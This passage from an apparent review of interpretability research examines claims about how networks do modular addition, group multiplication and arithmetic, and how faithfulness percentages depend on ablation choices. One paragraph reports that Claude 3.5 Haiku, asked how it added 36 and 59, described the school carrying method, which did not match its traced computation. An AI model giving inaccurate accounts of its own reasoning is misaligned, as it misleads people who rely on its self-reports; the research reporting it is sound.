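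Zhong and colleagues also adjusted the strength of attention gradually and saw a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other. However, their main plots include only networks whose number vectors form circles. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, 34.3% met this condition, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. The rest had vectors arranged in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these for later. Their results support the claim that networks with circular number vectors tend to behave like the Clock or the Pizza, depending on their attention, but most of the networks they trained did something else or something nobody had yet identified.

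### Attempts at a single account

McCracken and colleagues argue that the earlier papers mistook variations on one algorithm for different algorithms. Their account builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number can be identified by its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 has no smaller divisors to use, so they propose an approximate version. Each neuron is active for a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number where many of these sets overlap.

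The paper reports that multilayer perceptrons (networks without attention) and transformers "universally implement" this algorithm. Across a wide range of training settings, networks with one to four layers stayed accurate when fitted waves replaced their neurons. In deeper transformers, though, simple waves were enough only for the first layer, and later layers needed additional terms.

The title calls the result a "universal abstract algorithm", but the paper defines that algorithm loosely enough to include both the Clock and the Pizza as implementations. An appendix places the shared solution at Marr's computational level. On that reading, the networks use the same general strategy, and Zhong and colleagues could still be right that they carry it out differently.

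A later paper by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further. It says that networks with constant and ordinary attention "implement the same algorithm", and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The researchers examined the input to the feed-forward neurons in two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the activity at a given frequency formed a flat disc, as expected for the Pizza, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. They then compared many new networks (703 according to the main text, but 703 for each of four designs according to an appendix). The distributions for constant and ordinary attention were much closer to each other than to the distribution for networks that receive the two numbers side by side.

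This is strong evidence that the two designs treat their inputs similarly, but it doesn't fully settle which algorithm they use. The differences between designs were all statistically significant, so "the same" here means that the difference is small, and a section heading in the paper more cautiously says "nearly". The researchers also measured neurons before the activation function, which sets negative values to zero, while Nanda and colleagues measured them afterwards. A neuron can receive a sum of waves and output products of waves once the function has cut off part of the signal, so the two descriptions of the neurons do not necessarily conflict.

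*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filled in the last part of the calculation, using two-layer networks without attention, mainly with a modulus of 23. Each of the 512 neurons had a single frequency, and the neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle. Each neuron's output is noisy, but this even spread makes the errors cancel, so the group effectively takes a majority vote. The researchers proved this for a simplified activation function and observed the same patterns with the usual one.

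He et al. call their work a "full mechanistic interpretation" and say that earlier research did not fully explain how the neurons combine. Three years earlier, Nanda et al. had used "fully" to describe their own work on networks of a slightly different design. Both groups answered the questions they asked, but a reader of Nanda et al.'s abstract would not have guessed how much was still unexplained.

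### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is a special case of combining two operations from a group. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Researchers give a network two rearrangements, and it has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The order of the rearrangements matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

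Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this by matrix multiplication. Mathematicians can represent each member *a* of a group by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining operations:

ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The network would look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs and multiply them to get ρ(ab). It would then score each possible answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and adding up the diagonal of the result. This sum, called a character, is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations, and the procedure reduces to the Clock algorithm.

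"A Toy Model of Universality" takes its detailed evidence from one network trained on rearrangements of five objects. The characters of two matrix representations of these rearrangements explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and keeping only those two patterns in the logits reduced loss by 70%. The network's input vectors occupied 17 of 120 dimensions, exactly the number the two representations need. The abstract states that networks "consistently learn this algorithm", but describes the evidence for universality as mixed because networks differed in which representations they used.

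Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that individual neurons responded to simple facts about rearrangements, such as whether object 5 ends up in first place. Rearrangements that share such a fact form a coset. In their example, a neuron assigns each input a number according to its coset and adds the two numbers. The sum is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement puts 5 first, so if the neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer with 5 in that position. Facts about all 25 pairings of object and position are enough to identify any rearrangement without matrix multiplication.

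To test this, the researchers trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. For each neuron, they divided the variation in its input within cosets by the overall variation. The ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2% of neurons, and below one millionth for most of those. In 126 of the 128 five-object networks, removing the neurons that did not fit the pattern had no effect on accuracy.

They then altered the networks in ways that should break a coset circuit or leave it intact. Reversing the sign of one input's signal reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%. Both results match the coset theory's predictions, but they don't rule out the matrix theory, because the product of two matrices also stays the same when both change sign. A more telling test replaced the activation function with an absolute value. The coset theory predicts that this will help, since each neuron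 would then also register the negative sums it normally discards. Loss did fall, which the matrix theory doesn't explain.

The two groups studied nearly identical networks, but their main numbers can't be compared because they measure different things. Chughtai and colleagues' 84.8% comes from comparing one network's outputs with characters, while Stander and colleagues' 99.2% comes from comparing the inputs to individual neurons with cosets across many networks. The 84.8% is also not evidence for the matrix theory over the coset theory, because Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets shared by the right answer and a candidate produces scores that correlate with the same characters. The two groups disagree directly on whether the networks multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues report finding the product in neuron activity, but Stander and colleagues could find no evidence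 of it beyond one trivial case.

A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), proposed another description, the ρ-set circuit, and used it to derive proofs about the networks. Lan and colleagues report that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found both earlier explanations partly correct, but impossible to compare because of their experimental methods. McCracken and colleagues are more critical, and write that the coset results refute the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal.

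The shared evidence justifies saying that these networks' outputs follow patterns from representation theory and that most neurons respond to cosets. It does not justify the suggestion in both abstracts that the researchers identified the complete algorithm. Stander and colleagues also say they "completely reverse engineer" the network but, to their credit, advise the field to "treat proposed neural mechanisms as theories until they have been thoroughly tested".

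### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn addition as a by-product of predicting text, so there is less reason to expect them to use a single clean method. Three accounts from 2024 and 2025 became known for very different descriptions of how the models add.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models with six to eight billion parameters. They found that the models' activity for a number fits a helix, which combines a component that grows steadily with the number and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Patching in the fitted helix affected the models' answers much as the original activity did. In the abstract, they propose that the models use the Clock to turn the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*, but they acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the models' components do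 this. In small networks, that step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, so the evidence for trigonometric representations is much better than for a trigonometric algorithm.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, appeared a few months earlier and has almost the opposite title. It describes a "bag of heuristics" in which each of many neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit. The right answer gets the highest score because it fits more of the patterns than any other. The researchers sorted the neurons by type of pattern and found that these types together account for most of the models' accuracy.

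*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1, which does not match the traced features. The tracing method gives a satisfying account for only a minority of prompts.

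| Account | Models | Arithmetic studied | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1-8B | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | Combining helices with the Clock |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3-8B and 70B | Four operations on numbers that form a single token | Many simple heuristics |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums of two numbers of up to two digits | Rough size and last digit in parallel |

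The accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. The first two studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models cannot explain the whole disagreement. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 follows a simple heuristic, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, like one of the helix's circles. Anthropic's last-digit features have the same property. The researchers may therefore be describing similar activity at different scales and disagreeing about whether to call a large collection of partial rules an "algorithm".

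None of the three studies tested long numbers, which would make the alternatives easier to tell apart. Carrying works for numbers of any length, while a table of last digits and rough sizes works only for the cases it has entries for. Together, the studies show that several language models represent small numbers partly with repeating patterns, and that those patterns affect the models' sums. "Language models use trigonometry" goes beyond these findings in both method and scope, and "without algorithms" relies on a fairly strict definition of an algorithm.

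### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights. In late 2022, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that models do this by running a version of gradient descent, the step-by-step method of reducing error that people use to train networks. They showed how to set the weights of a simplified attention layer so that it performs one such step on linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. They then trained small attention-only networks on regression problems. The networks' predictions came close to those of this construction, and sometimes their weights did too.

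Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi replied in 2023 that the result might not apply to ordinary language models. The networks had been trained specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, while language models acquire this ability indirectly from text. The hand-set weights also differed from those of real models. In LLaMA-7B, they found that changing the order of the examples affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently.

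The original abstract mentions the attention-only design and the regression tasks, but the title omits both. A title such as "Small attention-only transformers trained on linear regression can learn in context by gradient descent" would have been accurate.

### When strong wording is justified

Strong wording is defensible for modular addition because Nanda and colleagues wrote down an exact formula for the network's scores, which let others derive predictions and check them. Zhong and colleagues worked out that the Clock's scores should not depend on the gap between the two numbers, and then found a network whose scores did. A vaguer claim, such as that the network "uses periodic structure", would have been consistent with that result, but researchers would have learned less from it.

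Later work also supports much of the original account. Researchers have found the waves in many kinds of network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures combines periodic features in the way the trigonometric identities describe. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five frequencies contain 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's number vectors, compared with about 75% in two networks without attention. It calls such patterns a "universal property" of networks that have grokked modular addition. The comparison used only one training run of each network, so the evidence for universality comes mostly from the other replications.

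The explanation of grokking has also led to successful predictions. Nanda and colleagues used their algorithm to define measures of progress during training, and these improved steadily long before accuracy on new sums jumped, but they said they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. That theory predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise, or acquire it only in part, and experiments then confirmed both new effects. These results support the idea of competing circuits, but they would be equally expected whether the generalising circuit was a Clock or a Pizza.

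The same survey still says that analysis "recovers the learned algorithm" in these networks and identifies it as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. Replication justifies confidence in the waves, their frequencies and their effect on the answer. But in 2026 researchers were still proposing new accounts of how networks combine the waves, so replication does not justify calling this "the" learned algorithm.

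*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained networks on data with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right, yet it reports regular wave patterns in their weights. Idealised networks built from the timing of those waves reached 95.8% accuracy. The paper concludes that grokking "sharpens" an algorithm that was already there. A more literal description is that the original weights contained most of the information needed to build the algorithm, although the networks almost never produced its answers.

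## How effect sizes are calculated

Researchers usually report the effect of a component or circuit as a percentage, such as "the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance". To calculate this percentage, they must choose a score, what to put in place of the components they remove, and what counts as 0%. Researchers make these choices differently but often call the result "faithfulness", so two faithfulness percentages may not be comparable.

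### Common measures

Most circuit papers start from the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of *d* makes the right answer e^d times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on the indirect object task corresponds to a factor of about 35. Halving the difference to 1.78 reduces the factor to about 6.

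Researchers turn the score into a percentage in one of two ways:

simple ratio = circuit's score / full model's score

normalised recovery = (circuit's score − ablated score) / (full model's score − ablated score)

The ablated score is the model's score after researchers ablate every component under study. If the full model scores 3.6, the circuit 3.1 and the fully ablated model 1.6, the simple ratio is 3.1/3.6, or 86%, while normalised recovery is (3.1 − 1.6)/(3.6 − 1.6), or 75%. The simple ratio is higher because it includes the 1.6 that the model scores without any of the components. The two formulas agree only when the ablated score is zero or the circuit's score equals the full model's.

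KL divergence compares the model's predictions for every token in the vocabulary, not just two answers. If P is the full model's probability for a token and Q is the circuit's, then:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of P × log(P / Q)

Suppose the full model gives the correct name a probability of 90% and an incorrect name 10%. A circuit that gives each name 50% has a KL divergence of 0.37 from the full model. A circuit that gives them 99% and 1% has a divergence of 0.14, even though it gives the correct name a higher probability than the full model does. KL divergence therefore counts overshoot as an error, while a recovery percentage goes above 100%.

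Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model scores the right answer above the alternatives. It doesn't measure the margin, so when the choice is between two names, a circuit could cut the logit difference from 3.6 to 0.1 on every prompt without lowering accuracy. This is how the disputed feed-forward patch in GPT-2 could remove almost half of the logit difference but change few answers.

Loss recovered is common in work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers replace a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

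loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the reconstruction) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The result depends heavily on the ablation, because a more damaging ablation gives the same autoencoder a higher score. Suppose the original loss is 3 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.5. If setting the activity to zero raises the loss to 13, the autoencoder recovers 95%. If replacing the activity with its average raises the loss only to 5, the autoencoder recovers 75%.

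Interchange intervention accuracy tests a hypothesis about what a feature stands for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the example of carrying the 1 in addition. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If a network adds as taught in school, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 42 to 32. The researchers patch the features that supposedly hold the carry and check whether the network also answers 32:

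interchange intervention accuracy = pairs with the predicted answer / all pairs

Distributed alignment search for the carry in Llama-3.1 8B had an accuracy of 52% averaged over layers and 66% at the best layer. Half of the test pairs use a random second sum, and the carry changes in only about half of those, so a patch that did nothing would score about 50% on them. The accuracy excludes every pair in which the model gets either original prompt wrong, so it covers only problems the model can already solve.

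| Measure | 0 or 0% | 100% | Above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | The model favours neither answer | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Simple ratio | The circuit favours neither answer | The circuit's score equals the full model's | The circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does |
| Normalised recovery | The circuit does no better than the ablated model | The circuit's score equals the full model's | The circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does |
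| KL divergence | The predictions are identical | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Accuracy | Every answer is wrong | Every answer is right | Impossible, unless researchers divide by the full model's accuracy |
| Loss recovered | The reconstruction is no better than ablation | The loss equals the original model's | The loss is lower than the original model's |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | The predicted answer never appears | The predicted answer always appears | Impossible |

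The simple ratio, normalised recovery and loss recovered can also be negative. A negative simple ratio means that the circuit scores the wrong answer above the right one. Negative normalised recovery or loss recovered means that the result is worse than ablating everything.

### Averages over prompts

Researchers also have to choose whether to average scores across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 4 and 0.2. The average scores are 2.5 for the full model and 2.1 for the circuit, so the ratio of averages is 84%. The circuit recovers 100% of the full model's score on the first prompt and 20% on the second, so the average of ratios is 60%. The ratio of averages is higher here because it gives more weight to prompts on which the full model scores highly.

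The average of ratios weights every prompt equally, but it can be unstable. If the full model scores 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit scores 1, the ratio for that prompt is 10,000%.

With both methods, scores that are too high on some prompts can cancel out scores that are too low on others. If the full model scores 2 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 1, both methods give 100%, even though the circuit is off by 50% on each prompt. To detect this, researchers have to report the spread across prompts or average the absolute errors.

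### The 87% score of the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the full model's average logit difference and the circuit's. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and the gap was 0.46, or 13%. They conclude that the circuit "achieves 87% of the performance" of the full model. The 87% is a ratio of averages, and Wang and colleagues did not subtract an ablated score.

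To run the circuit on its own, they kept each of its heads only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They replaced every other head output with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names, calculated separately for each sentence template. They left the feed-forward layers intact. The averages still carry the information that a name should come next, so the test measures only how well the circuit chooses the right name.

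The score alone does not favour this circuit over simpler ones. Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced circuit that left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and some of the other heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, or about 3%, so it was more faithful than the full circuit despite having half as many heads.

The researchers preferred the larger circuit because it did better on completeness. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the scores again. The two scores should stay close if the circuit is complete. They did for random sets of heads, but when the researchers searched for sets that would widen the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. This figure is separate from the paper's other 87%, which measures how well the circuit matches the full model.

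### How the score changes with the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. They identified six choices in any ablation experiment, including what to replace, what to replace it with and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Some of the figures below come from the researchers' LessWrong summary of the paper, which has the same title.

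| Change to the original test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Rises to almost 150% |
| Use a head's output on one other prompt instead of its average output | Falls, though not significantly when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position outside the circuit's heads | Falls |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | Rises substantially |
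| Use only prompts that name the recipient second | Higher than for prompts that name the recipient first |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average outputs | Rises; about four prompts reproduce the 87% |

The change from heads to connections matters most because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections. Keeping a head intact keeps its connections to other heads in the circuit, including some the circuit leaves out. Testing the connections is closer to the original claim and gives a result further from 100% than the published score. Miller and colleagues say that such a result would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to choose different connections.

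Scores for individual prompts vary even more than the averages. The middle half of these scores spans up to about 50 percentage points, and a few exceed 10,000%, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts is close to zero. Alexandre Variengien, who helped discover the circuit, wrote in a forum comment that the full model's logit difference has a standard deviation of around 30% of its mean. He still considered the circuit one of the best small descriptions of the model's behaviour, but said many other paths matter too.

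Problems also appear with KL divergence, which does not divide by the model's logit difference. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used it to look for the prompts on which circuits did worst, and found that the indirect object circuit differs considerably from the full model even on some ordinary prompts from the task.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. The first completes descriptions of Python functions, and its originally reported accuracy was 58%, against 56% for the full model. Its score dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues kept each head only at the positions the circuit specifies. The second recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced the whole model's activity with average activity, accuracy was about 33%, the level expected from guessing. When they used activity from a prompt about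 an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% because the replacement pushed the model towards that other sport. Ablating everything can therefore either remove information or add misleading information, depending on the replacement, and this changes the zero point of normalised recovery.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so some of these differences are not errors. They illustrate this with a tiny hand-built network that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, but replacing its activity with activity from another prompt does not. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only when the ablation sets it to zero.

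An earlier study used zero ablation to define the correct circuit for this network, then tested three search algorithms that instead replace activations with values from other prompts. All three seemed to perform poorly. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the algorithms' kind of ablation and made two of the algorithms search for connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

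The choice of ablation does not always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has learned from examples to add 1 to every sum. Ablating a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every test prompt, whether the researchers replaced the heads' activity with zeros, averages or activity chosen for each prompt. All-or-nothing findings like this are less likely to depend on the choice of ablation than a score of 87%, which could easily be higher or lower with another method.

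### Choices in activation patching

Activation patching involves similar choices. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual version, in which the copied activity comes from a normal prompt and goes into a corrupted one:

patching effect = (patched score − corrupted score) / (normal score − corrupted score)

This is normalised recovery with the corrupted run as its zero point, so the result depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods. One replaces a key word with a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", and the other adds random noise to the word's vector. An influential study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early and middle feed-forward layers. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16. With word replacement, the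 peak was a fifth to a half as high and no longer stood out.

They suspect that noise disrupts the model instead of just removing information. When they added noise to the repeated name in the indirect object task, the Name Movers' average attention to the right name fell from 0.58 to 0.26, close to the 0.21 for the other name. Restoring the output of the S-Inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after word replacement.

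The effect size also depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda compared effects at the last token of a fact's subject with effects at its middle tokens. With word replacement, the effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large when they measured probability and 1.22 times as large when they measured logit difference. A claim that models recall facts at the last subject token would therefore look much stronger with probability.

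Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that lower the right answer's score. In one test, the corrupted prompts left the right name with a probability of only 0.0005. The two Negative Name Movers could hardly reduce that further, so neither showed up, although both did with logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement and logit difference where possible, but their results don't establish a single correct experiment. They missed most of the three Name Movers when they corrupted the repeated name, but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first mention of each name.

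### Whether the field has settled on a convention

By 2025 the field had a candidate for a standard, but it has not adopted it consistently. Mueller and colleagues wrote that circuit metrics were "largely not standardized" and that researchers used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted to find components that help the model do the task, and others wanted to reproduce its behaviour, including its weaknesses. The benchmark uses normalised recovery with a fixed set of replacement prompts and gives each purpose its own summary. Researchers measure recovery *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size:

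integrated circuit performance ratio = area under the curve of *f*

integrated circuit-model distance = area between the curve of *f* and 1

A recovery of 120% raises the performance ratio but also increases the distance, for which 0 is the best score. By October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) had described these two measures as the usual summary of faithfulness.

Many papers that report a single circuit still use other formulas, including five that report a measure called faithfulness. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studies how models check arithmetic, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) studies models that process both images and text, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits from single neurons. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts models to languages with little training data, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies how the choice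 of prompts affects circuits.

| Paper | How it calculates faithfulness |
|---|---|
| *The Validation Gap* | Simple ratio of logit differences for each prompt, then the average |
| *Same Task, Different Circuits* | Normalised recovery for each prompt, then the average |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Averages first, then normalised recovery |
| *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* | Accuracy that the circuit retains |
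| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | KL divergence, where lower is better |

The score has a different meaning when researchers use it as a target. *The Validation Gap* kept adding connections until the circuit scored between 99% and 101%. The high score therefore results from the stopping rule, and the informative number is how many connections the circuit needed.

The measured size of a circuit can depend on the faithfulness target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to resist misleading inputs. On the indirect object task, the ordinary model needed the smaller circuit at 70% faithfulness, and the two models tied at 80% to 85%. At 90%, the ordinary model needed 4,000 connections and the other needed 1,000. A paper that reported only one of these targets could conclude that either model is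 simpler or that they are equal, depending on the target it chose.

Some researchers choose an ablation partly because circuits can pass it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaces a component's activity with its average. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the activity with any other activity that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. The paper reports that even one part of this test was much harder to satisfy. The researchers argue that using averages loses little, but they hope future work will meet the stricter standard.

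Even with a shared formula, a higher faithfulness score does not guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same search method and finds that the one with the higher score sometimes does worse on new prompts. In those cases, choosing by faithfulness lowered one method's performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points when the researchers used zeros as replacements. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that circuits often reproduce a model's right answers better than its mistakes.

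One response is to report several measures. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) runs six kinds of test because a single faithfulness score can reverse the ranking of methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a framework with five dimensions. These proposals make it harder for one convenient choice to decide a result, but they show that researchers had not agreed on a standard by late 2026.

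### Self-repair

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because later parts of the model may compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, removing all three Name Mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, even though they write the correct name to the output more strongly than any other heads.

The apparent contradiction comes from two definitions of an effect. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the right answer's logit itself, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers remove the component and let the later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

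self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

In one example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the actual change minus the change expected from losing the direct contribution, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so ablation understates the head's direct contribution by 60%.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a seven-billion-parameter model. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about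 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. One simpler mechanism involves the Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of names that earlier heads have promoted and so have less to suppress when the Name Movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect object task to the two Negative Name Movers.

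Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division enlarges the other components' contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they advise against treating the figure as precise.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies greatly between heads, and even between tokens for the same head, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed percentage. Sometimes it exceeds the head's original effect, and the model improves when the head is removed. They argue that this is less of a problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out anyway. It is a bigger problem for borderline components and for any claim about how much a component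 contributes.

The total effect measures what happens when a head is deleted, and the direct effect measures what the head adds in normal use. Both are valid measures. The 5% is a total effect, so it is a good estimate of what deleting the head would do but a poor estimate of what the head normally adds.

### What a percentage needs alongside it

The most useful figures to report alongside a percentage are the raw scores of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model. With all three, a reader can calculate both the simple ratio and normalised recovery, and can see whether the full model scores far enough above the ablated one for a percentage to mean much. For the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues give the full model's score (3.56) and the gap between it and the circuit's score (0.46), but not the score with every head ablated, so a reader can check the 87% but can't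 convert it into normalised recovery.

Raw scores are meaningful only if researchers describe what they ablated, what they replaced it with and at which token positions. They also need to say whether they averaged before or after dividing, and how much the result varied between prompts. If they report a single component's contribution, they should say whether they measured its direct or total effect. A random baseline and an estimate of sampling error help show whether the score could be due to chance, and coverage shows how much of the behaviour the score applies to.

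When several ablations are reasonable, results from more than one are the best evidence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments using average activity in place of zeros. A range such as "between 75% and 90%, depending on the ablation" is less impressive than "87%", but it gives readers a better idea of what another laboratory would find.

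## Partial results in abstracts, summary tables and blog posts

Researchers can rarely explain everything a component does, and careful ones report how much their explanation leaves out. That figure often appears deep in the text, while most readers see only the abstract, a row in someone else's table or a company's announcement. These shorter accounts can omit the limits of a result or change what its percentages mean.

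Researchers use "coverage" to mean either the share of tested cases in which an explanation holds or the share of a component's total effect that the explanation reproduces. Suppose a head raises the right answer's logit by 10 on one prompt and by 1 on each of nine others, and a researcher can explain only the first increase. The explanation covers 10% of the cases but 10/19, or 53%, of the effect.

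### The 76.9% in *Copy Suppression*

*Copy Suppression*, by Callum McDougall and colleagues, is about a single attention head in GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Movers in the indirect object circuit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which can make "war" the top prediction. The 2023 abstract presents this as the head's "one main role across the entire training distribution" and reports that the researchers can explain 76.9% of the head's impact.

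To get this figure, they ran the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and compared two ablations. The first replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. The second kept only the part that fits the copy suppression account. It preserved the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and within that output it preserved only what lowers the token's own logit. For each ablation, the researchers averaged the KL divergence from the normal model's predictions:

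effect explained = 1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression kept / average divergence with the whole direct effect removed)

Keeping only copy suppression left 23.1% of the divergence, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. This does not mean that the head suppresses copying in 76.9% of cases. The paper also reports percentages of cases, and some of the figures are close enough to confuse.

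| Figure | Out of | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 76.9% | The head's average direct effect on OpenWebText | The effect that copy suppression reproduces |
| 80% | Predictions sampled from the 5% where the head helps the model most | Those that meet three criteria for copy suppression |
| 78.2% | Pairs of tokens in OpenWebText with more than 10% attention between them | Those where the attended token is among the ten that the head suppresses most |
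| 84.7% | All tokens in the vocabulary | Those among the ten most suppressed when the head attends only to them |
| 95.7% | All tokens in the vocabulary | Those that attract the head's attention most when the model predicts them, in an idealised calculation |

The 80% figure comes closest to a share of cases in ordinary text, but it covers only the 5% of predictions where the head is most useful. Those predictions account for half of the head's benefit to the model, and the other half is spread over the remaining 95%.

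An appendix shows that the 76.9% depends on the choice of measure. Copy suppression explained 82% of the effect when the researchers used the model's average loss instead of KL divergence, but 45% when they used the absolute change in loss on each prediction. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so many of these changes cancel out in an ordinary average.

The researchers also applied the 76.9% measure to other heads in the last three layers. The head they studied scored highest, but many others scored above 50%, so part of the score probably reflects how much the ablation lets through rather than anything specific to copy suppression. In a stricter test of the attention step, they recalculated where the head attends using only the tokens the model was predicting. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments.

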